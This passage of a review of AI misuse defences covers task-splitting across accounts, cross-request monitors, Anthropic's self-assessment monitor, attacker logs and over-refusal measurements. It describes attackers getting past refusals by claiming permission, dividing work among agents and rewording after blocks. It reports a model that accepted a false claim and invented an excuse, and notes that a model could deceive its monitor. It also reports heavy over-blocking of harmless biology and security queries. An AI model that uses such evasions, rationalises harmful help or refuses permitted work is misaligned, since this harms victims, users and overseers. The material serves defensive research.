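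Real traffic is harder to search. Among 50,000 real user queries, the top result came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when the researchers added five similar-looking queries from other tasks for each test question. With more competing tasks in the collection, the top result for pieces of harmful tasks was right only 51.3% to 62.2% of the time, depending on the search model. The 91.2% precision comes from the smaller test, where harmful tasks were common, so it is a poor guide to how many ordinary users the system would flag.

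A wrong match could also make innocent people look dangerous by combining their unrelated questions into an apparent plan. The provider would have to store and search sensitive conversations, which raises questions about consent, how long the data is kept and who can see it. Liao and colleagues present the method as a way to select cases for review and do not consider it ready to deploy as a complete defence.

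### Connecting separate accounts by what they ask

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) look for campaigns that use many accounts. They built a test attack in which one model directs several agents, each with a narrow, ordinary-looking job. A standard monitor that read each agent's transcript separately caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

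Their defence still gives each request its own suspicion score, but also clusters it with similar requests from other accounts. When a request looks fairly suspicious, or a cluster collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. Most requests never reach this last step, so the defence adds negligible delay to about 99% of traffic.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2%, and the standard one caught 75.0% at a similar false-positive rate. Six people then spent two months attacking the system, knowing fully how it worked. They found that changing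 vocabulary could split one campaign across several clusters, so the researchers made the monitor check a set of related clusters.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the provider has no usable account information. It compares the meaning of requests using two text encoders. One is trained to group pieces of the same harmful goal, and the other, which stays unchanged, is used to check that the system isn't just grouping people interested in the same topic. The researchers report that it detected more than 76% of harmful goals with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

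This is far lower than the clustering monitor's false-positive rate. However, most of TwinGate's harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and conversations, and probably few asked for the same information as a piece of an attack. Attacks are harder to distinguish from harmless requests when many innocent people ask for the same information as the attacker.

### Why the requests alone cannot settle the question

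Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved a limit for that situation in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They distinguish requests that a provider can link to one another, for example through an account, from requests whose answers reach the same person. An attacker with several unconnected accounts receives all the answers, but the provider cannot link the requests.

Suppose three accounts each ask one of the questions about the key, the dance and the left-handed guest. All three may belong to one reader who wants the ending, or to three strangers. The wording, order, timing and account details can be identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only this information must treat them alike. If it allows all three questions, it may help an attacker, and if it blocks one, it may turn away an innocent reader.

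A more capable monitor can't overcome this limit by reading the model's answers or activations. The model computes both from the same requests, so they contain no extra information about who will combine the answers.

The researchers also calculated the best possible trade-off, under these assumptions:

- The attacker makes one attempt at each piece, follows a fixed plan and has no other way to complete the task.
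- For every piece, some innocent users ask for the same thing. These are matched innocent requests.
- The provider has no evidence about which of the matching requests is the attacker's, so each is equally likely.
- Each request counts towards only one piece of one task.

The attacker needs every piece, so the cheapest defence is to block the piece that the fewest innocent users want. Let D be the number of matched innocent requests for that piece, added up over all protected tasks, and let B be the average number of innocent requests that the provider is willing to block. The lowest possible attack success rate is then

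max(0, 1 − B/D)

Suppose 20 innocent readers ask about the key, 12 about the dance and 8 about left-handed guests. Blocking every question about left-handed guests stops the attack but also turns away eight innocent readers. If the publisher will accept only two wrongful blocks on average, it can block these questions only a quarter of the time, so the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. This would be true even if the monitor had unlimited computing power and interpreted every request perfectly.

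### When defence can work, and what retries change

The provider can do better if it can recognise innocent users. If questions about left-handed guests nearly always come from the established accounts of a few book clubs, the publisher can allow those accounts and block newcomers who ask the same thing. This stops an attacker with a new account even though the question is ordinary.

On the researchers' data, this rule could in theory stop every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.80% of matched innocent requests. When innocent users also arrived through new accounts, the same protection required blocking 17.54% of innocent requests. Real services probably fall between these extremes. Across 800 random groupings of the innocent requests, a rule that blocked newcomers but stayed within a 1% limit let a median of 80.2% of attacks succeed.

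Retries weaken even the favourable case. At the same 1% limit, attack success rises from zero with one attempt to about 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The provider must block every attempt to stop a persistent attacker, but each blocked retry by an innocent user also counts towards the limit. Part of the increase therefore comes from counting blocked requests. If the provider instead counts each innocent user once, and only when all their attempts are blocked, the best possible trade-off does not change with the number of retries.

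A larger problem is that the attacker learns from each decision whether an approach worked. Suppose the best approach gets each of three pieces through 20% of the time, and every attempt is independent. The attacker obtains all three about 71% of the time with ten attempts per piece and 99.6% of the time with 30. The provider learns much less from its own decisions, because it can't tell from a block whether the sender was an attacker. In a simulation, an automated attacker that learned only from being allowed or blocked reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

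### Ten policies with a limit on wrongful blocks

Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested how close practical defences come to this limit. They kept a synthetic cybersecurity programming task only if two commercial models refused the full request, an unguarded local model failed to complete it, and separate answers to its pieces combined into a working program. They then wrote innocent requests for the same pieces of code and checked that the answers passed the same tests.

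The main collection contains 91 tasks, made up of 365 pieces, and 11,393 matched innocent requests. During testing, the researchers rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising a writing style. A policy was acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of matched innocent requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ordinary ones. The table shows the results for the 21 tasks in the final test, with one attempt per piece.

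| Policy | Attack success | Matched innocent requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.61% | 1.320% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 0.498% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.64% | 0.641% | 0.135% |
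| Judge with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.44% | 1.377% | 0% |
| Judge with a list of capabilities requested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching to known pieces, with a record of those released | 93.88% | 1.419% | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of the pieces, one record for everyone | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

The best policy within both limits stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. The last policy is given information that no real provider would have about exactly which piece each request supplies. It stops every attack, but only by blocking more than a fifth of the matched innocent requests. When it keeps a separate record for each account, it blocks no innocent requests, but an attacker who uses new accounts always succeeds. A reference policy that is also given the identity of whoever will combine the answers stops every attack without blocking anyone else.

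On 11 families of tasks that the defences had not been trained on, with about 12 matched innocent requests for each attack request, every acceptable policy let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them on the second. With only one matched innocent request per attack request, the lowest attack success rate under any acceptable policy was 39.8% on the first attempt, rising to 84.2% by the fifth. A provider can therefore protect a capability more easily if few innocent users need one of its pieces.

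The comparison is a weak test of the individual defences. The four policies with language-model judges used a small model (2 billion parameters) and cut each request to 400 characters. Most of the matched innocent requests began with a long introduction, so the cut usually removed the actual question. The version of TwinGate in the table also worked from shortened text. These limits don't affect the proof, but it does depend on how many innocent users ask for the same pieces and how recognisable they are. Nobody has measured either on a real service.

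This may also explain why clustering worked for Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. Their harmless traffic was ordinary coding and web tasks, and their attackers left related traces in several accounts. The proof, by contrast, concerns attackers whose requests are indistinguishable from those of innocent users.

Research on a related problem, copying a model through thousands of accounts, supports the same conclusion. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) proves that if real users behave exactly like a campaign in a share π of weeks, a monitor with false alarms in at most a share α of weeks can detect the campaign at most α/π of the time. If α is 1% and π is 10%, the monitor can detect at most 10% of the campaign's weeks. Khilar's monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, but those campaigns controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts.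 When the campaign controlled 2.5% or less, no usable version of the monitor worked.

### Adding evidence or limiting what answers can do

The requests don't show who receives the answers, so Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for evidence elsewhere. Providers could link accounts more reliably, consider an account's reputation, or use payment and rate limits to make it harder to create new identities and try repeatedly. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also propose stronger identity or payment checks, and note that an attacker who keeps changing accounts may leave other signs.

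Linking even some of the accounts could help. Starting with 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts by looking for others whose requests shifted in the same direction. The test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could set an ideal threshold, so a real search would probably find fewer.

These measures reduce users' access and privacy. Identity checks require people to hand over personal information, and may exclude those who can't or don't want to provide it. Reputation rules favour established customers over newcomers, and a rate limit can stop a student with many questions as well as an attacker. Privacy-preserving credentials, which let people prove something about themselves without revealing who they are, could reduce the loss of privacy, but they would help against this attack only if one person could not easily collect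 many of them.

A provider can also control what people do with the answers. It can give sensitive tools only to authorised users, run code in an isolated environment, or release some results only after further checks. These controls suit agents better than chatbots, because an agent's actions pass through systems that someone can restrict. They would not help the publisher, because a reader can combine three facts about a novel without any tools.

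## What do attackers and providers do in practice?

Most of the attacks described so far may differ from what criminals type, because researchers wrote them to test particular defences. Logs from criminals' own computers give some idea of the difference. Providers have also begun to describe how they look for misuse in live traffic.

### What attackers' own logs show

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor record prompts on the computer that runs them. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) analyses a collection of these records and related files. Hackers had accidentally exposed the collection online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

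Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, reports that most of the time attackers in the collection simply wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied. Claims to own the target were among the most common methods, and calling the work a security contest or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws) also worked well. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. It calls the collection significant but gives no total for attackers, sessions or prompts, only counts for individual cases, such as five sessions for a bulk-mail operation and 64 for someone testing the security of Brazilian websites. It also gives no figures for how often attackers split tasks or how often a claim of permission worked.

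The headline of Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, emphasizes task splitting. Talos describes this technique as effective, but gives at least as much weight to attackers simply claiming to have permission.

The bulk-mail case shows that such a claim may need little support to persuade a model. The operator wanted to send messages to old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the site. The model reversed its view and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also invented an innocent explanation for file names suggesting that the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

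In the novel example, this would be a reader who asks for the ending and claims to be the author's editor. Decoding the request or reading it alongside earlier ones wouldn't help much, because the reader asks for the ending openly. The right response depends on whether the claim is true.

The clearest case of decomposition is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks without human help. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with separate roles and wrote 15 playbooks, each covering one stage of an attack. No agent was given the whole goal, and the instructions used neutral verbs instead of aggressive ones. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected, and the operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia. The toolkit resembles the distributed attacks researchers have built as tests, so the threat those tests simulate is plausible.

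Models sometimes refused, but often too late or inconsistently. One user asked for a tool to test a home network's protection against floods of traffic. The model raised concerns only after it had supplied the basic tool, by which time the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. In the Brazilian case, the model refused to run one exploit without written authorisation, but in other conversations it accepted claims such as "my own server" and tried passwords. Another attacker was refused, then completed the work with a model that had no safety training.

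### What the logs cannot show

Talos could study only people who left their files exposed. More careful attackers may use codes and ciphers more often, so the lack of sophisticated encoding in these logs is little evidence that they avoid it. The logs come largely from coding tools and mostly concern hacking and fraud, so they are weak evidence about attempts to get help with biological or chemical weapons, for which providers have built their strictest classifiers. A log on the attacker's computer shows what the model answered, but may not show whether the provider later noticed and closed the account.

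A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison with innocent users, who make the same claims. One set of files listed which systems a real bug-bounty programme allowed people to test and which were off limits. The model helped produce more than 40 findings, and Talos judged the work legitimate. In other cases, Talos could not tell whether someone was working for a client or had made up the story to get past the model. Nobody can work out from these logs how often users who claim to have permission are lying.

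Providers' records are biased differently, because they contain only the misuse the provider noticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes them as its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The two sources show that attackers use these methods, but not how common each one is.

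### Having the model review the conversation

In October 2026 Anthropic described a monitor that it had been using since June. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that after each reply the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a compact assessment, which covers:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm
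- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence reason for the assessment.

The user never sees the assessment, and the system leaves it out of the rest of the conversation, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an account of the work on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The method takes little extra compute because it reuses work the model has already done. For every token, the model's attention layers compute two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which let the model use information from that token when it processes later ones. The service keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. By the end of the reply, the cache already holds the keys and values for the conversation.

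Suppose a conversation has 20,000 tokens, and the instruction and the assessment have 30 each. A separate classifier of the same size would have to process all 20,000 tokens plus its own rules, while self-assessment processes only 60 new ones. Each new token still draws on the 20,000 before it, so the reduction in computing is smaller than these counts suggest, but it is still large. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing on real traffic, compared with nearly a quarter for some systems that use a separate model. Anthropic's probe-based classifiers, described earlier, add about as little computing, but they cover a narrow set of harms.

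Training had two stages, according to 凤凰网. In the first, Claude learned to imitate example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the full safety rules. Only errors in the assessments counted, so Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful requests or the replies in the examples. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, correctly identifying violations and their type, recording refusals, and giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

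### What the 78% figure means

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a model working from written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two AI systems and don't reflect types of harm that both miss. 凤凰网 lists this as a limit of the method, since Claude inherits the blind spots of the model used to train it.

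More capable models catch more violations. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false-positive rate. Anthropic also tried removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Claude still caught these harms almost as often, including at least 80% of the fraud. This matters for disguised requests because attackers can invent disguises or schemes that the training examples don't cover.

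Misuse is rare, so most flags would be wrong even at this false-positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 14 would be correct. To help deal with this, Anthropic's system groups flags by organisation every night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

To see why this helps, suppose the system reports any account with at least three flags in a day. An innocent user with 20 conversations would reach three flags about 0.1% of the time if false alarms were independent, while an attacker with five harmful conversations would reach three about 93% of the time. In practice, false alarms are not independent. A security researcher may discuss attacks all day and be flagged in most conversations. An administrator can list the permitted research targets for such users in the review instruction, and Claude then flags only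 attacks on other targets.

Since June, Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. In one case, reported by 凤凰网, Anthropic found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer and sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the method led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

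These were large operations, and some of their conversations were evidently suspicious enough to flag. An attacker who carefully splits a harmful task across separate conversations may not trigger any flags, which would leave the provider with no flagged conversations to group.

Hierarchical summarisation, an earlier method described in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, might do better on this point. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal harm that exists only across many interactions, such as a click farm (many accounts or posts used to fake popularity), without first finding a problem in any single one. However, a summary can lose the detail that connects the pieces. For example, "asked about a character in a novel" would not help anyone identify the reader's plan.

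### Could a fooled model excuse itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that has persuaded Claude to help may also persuade it that nothing was wrong. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker has not already persuaded it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both, using self-assessment for subtle misuse alongside fixed controls that a model cannot be persuaded to drop.

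The way the cache works gives this objection some technical support. A model reads from left to right, so it has already processed the whole conversation when it receives the instruction to review it. A separate check can put the safety rules first, where they influence how the model reads everything that follows. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, also distinguishes the computation of adding a safety question to a stored conversation from that of giving the model a safety prompt about the same content.

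However, a model that helps with something harmful can often identify the harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that older models answered requests they could correctly identify as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than 50% for Mistral Large. The GPT-4 results on checking prompts, described earlier, show the same pattern. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports something similar in agents that operate phones. Their awareness of harm seems to be suppressed while they carry out a task, and three different defences restored it. A review after the reply could catch many of these failures, although in the phone study an external detector offered the best balance of cost and performance.

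Self-assessment is less likely to catch a failure like the one in the bulk-mail case, where the model accepted a false claim and added its own argument for it. The conversation it reviewed would include both. A separate classifier might be less likely to accept the claim, but it couldn't check it either.

The 78% figure covers harmful requests whether or not Claude refused them, so it is inconclusive. Claude presumably wasn't fooled when it refused, and those conversations should be easier to flag. A better test would count only conversations where Claude gave harmful help.

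Anthropic's own experiment with live blocking is the closest evidence. 凤凰网 reports that when self-assessment blocked attacks as they happened, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. The reported explanation is that attackers could see which message had triggered the block and keep rewording it. The result doesn't separate this problem from that of a fooled reviewer, but it does show that a determined attacker who gets feedback can often find a version that Claude answers and its self-assessment doesn't block.

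Anthropic therefore uses the method in the background, where attackers get no such feedback. Used this way, it detects misuse but doesn't prevent it. The provider can still close the account, look for related ones and improve the classifiers that block answers. These steps help more against a scam that runs for weeks than against someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

Self-assessment would also be a poor check on a model that misbehaves on its own. A future model that learned to deceive users in its replies could also deceive the provider in its assessments.

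### Monitoring without keeping the data

Detecting misuse spread over many requests requires storing those requests. Many companies, however, require zero data retention, meaning that the provider stores none of their prompts or answers. Safeguards for these customers have traditionally checked each request separately and are therefore vulnerable to decomposition. Anthropic has been moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Its stated reason is to detect misuse across requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's analysis.

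Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is an attempt to satisfy both demands. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced it in September, after work with more than 100 customers, and a public beta followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes how it works:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys.
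2. Automated systems read the stored conversations and look for harmful patterns across requests.
3. If they find one, they create a record called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. (This is unrelated to a developer's safety case for a model.)
4. The customer's security team retrieves the record and investigates.

Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations, and Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on them. The customer pays for the storage.

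Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, described in Anthropic's September report, as an example of the kind of attack that makes this necessary. An AI agent gave parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. EFS may also catch thieves who use a company's stolen credentials, or an agent that breaks into a database its user never asked it to access.

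The design seems best suited to customers that are victims or have a dishonest employee. If the customer is the attacker, warning its own security team achieves little. EFS also monitors only one organisation's traffic, so the limits on linking separate accounts remain. Pogorelec reports no detection or false-positive rates, so outsiders cannot judge how well EFS finds a decomposed task among thousands of ordinary ones.

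Little public information seems to exist about similar monitoring at other companies. Amazon and Google run EFS themselves for Claude customers on Bedrock and Google's cloud, keeping the whole data flow in their own environments, so both companies do monitor across requests. This doesn't show what Google does for Gemini, where the published evidence mostly concerns probes that check individual prompts. OpenAI's published work on monitoring, discussed earlier, mostly concerns what its own models do and contains little about how the company connects users' requests.

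### Which safeguards developers combine

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, describes how leading developers try to prevent people outside governments from carrying out cyberattacks and attacks with weapons of mass destruction. It covers five safeguards, including monitoring, and sorts them into three levels. The last column below applies each of them to the attacks in this section.

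| Level | Safeguard | What it can do about disguised, split or falsely authorised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Filtering the data used for initial training | Removes some dangerous knowledge, but probably not the ordinary facts that a split request asks for |
| Model | Further training, including refusal training | Helps if the model recognises the harm in the request |
| Deployment | Monitoring | Can catch requests that the model answers, and can connect several requests |
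| Deployment | Access control | Can check a claim of permission before the user gets risky capabilities |
| Governance | Evaluations before release | Estimate how much a model could help an attacker, and so how strong the other safeguards must be |

Access control deserves more attention than it usually gets in jailbreak research. Many of the people in the Talos logs made their requests openly, with a claim that nobody checked. Providers cannot verify who owns a server by getting better at reading prompts or activations.

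One safeguard can also help improve another. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how staff who find harmful outputs can work with the training teams to change the reward models, which score answers during training, or adjust the instructions given to models already in use.

Outsiders can check some of this more fully than the rest. Anthropic has published attack counts and costs for its classifiers, but its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that its protections against weapons misuse were adequate, is redacted. The company withheld proprietary details, early analyses and information that could help attackers. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a monitor would help people get past it, but it means readers have to trust the company about what it withheld.

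Comparing developers is harder still because they have no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so one company may rate a vulnerability as high-risk while another considers it minor. Anthropic proposed a scale for its Fable 5 model and invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks related to cyberattacks.

A provider may also publish a list of safeguards that are not all switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. The same article describes an unusual check on a draft company risk report, in which Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a statement that the model had a conflict of interest.

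## What do these defences cost users with innocent requests?

Misuse is rare, so even a monitor that seldom makes mistakes will flag more innocent users than attackers. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. If the service refuses every flagged request, it refuses about 111 innocent users for each attacker it stops.

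A second check on the flagged conversations can remove many of these errors. The table shows results for two possible error rates on innocent conversations, assuming the second check catches 90% of the harmful conversations it receives.

| Checks used | Harmful conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
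| Both, if the second wrongly flags 2% of what it receives | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| Both, if the second wrongly flags 20% of what it receives | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

The lower error rate is hard to achieve because the only innocent conversations that reach the second check are ones that already looked suspicious. The second check also lets nine more attacks through.

Escalating a request to another program inconveniences the user much less than refusing it, because the user probably never notices a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage of Anthropic's 2026 system escalated about 110 times as many requests as the whole system refused. Human review reduces users' privacy, since in the example above a stranger would have to read 10,000 innocent conversations to find 90 harmful ones.

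### What providers have measured

Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, which covered chemical weapons, on traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 38 extra refusals per 10,000 requests. The 2026 system also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the December 2025 shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored live queries without acting on them and would have refused 0.05%, or five per 10,000.

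The new design explains only part of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries. Their exchange classifier refused 0.038%, and their two-stage cascade 0.036%, slightly less than the final system. Much of the improvement over the 2025 figure therefore probably came from different thresholds, training data or traffic.

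Flag rates also depend on whether they are counted per session or per query. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has broader safeguards, which Anthropic said were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a session has 20 queries and flags are independent, a rate of 5% per session corresponds to about 0.26% per query. Both figures include requests that the safeguards were right to stop, so neither is a false-positive rate.

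### Who gets flagged

A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for a few users. If everyone sent the same number of queries, and one user in 1,000 had half of theirs refused while nobody else had any refused, the overall rate would be only 0.05%.

Fable 5 shows how uneven the burden can be. Its classifiers screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch newsletter, collected results from outside evaluators who encountered these safeguards. The table compares these results with Anthropic's own average.

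| What people used Fable 5 for | Share refused or passed to the weaker model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI, a company that tests models, also scored Fable 5 in two ways. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's main index when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. Looking only at this index would miss a much larger drop on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards must therefore have blocked more than a third of those questions, none of which asks for help with a weapon.

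SC Media cited public reports from security researchers, including the head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, that Fable 5 blocked harmless security tasks. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that ordinary terms such as "CVEs", the standard identifiers for known software flaws, frequently triggered the safeguards. These reports don't include counts, but they are consistent with the results from Vals AI.

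Some of this over-blocking was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it expected better classifiers to take weeks or months longer. It also kept a safety margin, so the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. Harmless and dangerous requests are hard to separate in biology. For example, researchers developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

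In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no attack success rates from before and after the change, so it is unclear whether attacks became easier.

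### How researchers test for over-refusal

The best-known test is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes it as 450 prompts, a mix of harmless questions that sound dangerous and similar prompts that are unsafe. One harmless question is "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A model that reacts to the word "bomb" will refuse to answer it. Models can't pass by answering everything, because they would fail on the unsafe prompts.

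XSTest, which uses harmless requests with alarming wording, no longer separates the leading models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores between 0.95 and 0.99 for six models from different companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same models scored between 0.40 and 0.98 on HarmBench's harmful requests. XSTest is still useful for testing separate monitors. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4% for a new guard model. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, where alarming wording is much rarer.

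Later tests cover particular fields or match harmful requests with harmless ones more closely. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a part of the security benchmark CyberSecEval that contains 750 harmless coding requests resembling attempts at a cyberattack. FORTRESS, from Scale Labs, pairs each expert-written adversarial prompt with a harmless one, so developers can measure both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals on the same subject.

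On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combined several of these tests into the Artificial Analysis Safety Index (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index uses versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and the over-refusal test OR-Bench, along with the company's own test of common jailbreak techniques. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

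A single score can hide a large difference in how often models refuse harmless requests. Suppose a score gives refusals of harmful requests twice the weight of answers to harmless ones. A model that gets 90% right on both would score 90. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 80% of harmless ones would also score 90, although it refuses twice as many harmless requests. Anyone choosing a model for a hospital or a security team would need the two rates separately.

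The index also leaves out the cases that cause the most trouble for professionals, where the right answer depends heavily on judgement or context. It starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a model with a good score may still refuse a virologist's legitimate request.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include separate safety filters, but runs open models without such filters. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a motivated attacker could obtain, but it is less useful for comparing over-refusal, because a company that adds a strict filter to an open model could turn away many more users than the index suggests.

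### Innocent codes, riddles and role-play

Ordinary over-refusal tests use plain language, and tests of encoded requests mostly use harmful ones. Neither kind shows what happens to someone who sends a harmless message in code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes, and sent each in three forms:

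- **Plain text:** the request as written.
- **Instructions only:** the same plain request inside a template that announces an encoding and asks the model to work with it.
- **Encoded:** the same template, with letters in the request replaced by near-identical characters from other alphabets.

The table gives the share of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Harmless, plain text | Harmless, instructions only | Harmless, encoded | Harmful, encoded |
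|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 83% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 12% | 33% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16% | 46% | 50% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 12% | 64% | 91% |

Llama refused nearly everything in this format, so its high refusal rate is no evidence that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would still rank it first. The instructions caused most of Llama's refusals of harmless requests, even before any letters were changed, while the altered letters caused almost all of Qwen's.

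Training can reduce refusals of harmless requests without eliminating them. Tülu 3 has public versions from successive stages of its training, which included harmless examples meant to reduce over-refusal. Between the first and last of these versions, the refusal rate for harmless encoded requests fell from 79% to 48%, while the rate for harmful encoded requests fell only from 99% to 94%. The rate for harmless plain requests fell from 45% to 16%, so the last version still refused harmless requests three times as often when they were encoded.

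The effect also depends on the code. When the researchers used bold mathematical letters instead, Llama refused 41% of harmless requests and Qwen 9%. All four models are small, and few innocent people write with letters from other alphabets, so these rates are a poor guide to what users of commercial services experience.

People have good reasons to send ciphers to a model. AFP reported in October 2026, in *‘Mixed feelings’*, that people had used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. These successes show that current commercial models will work on at least some real ciphers, but they can't be used to estimate a refusal rate, because failed requests are unlikely to make the news.

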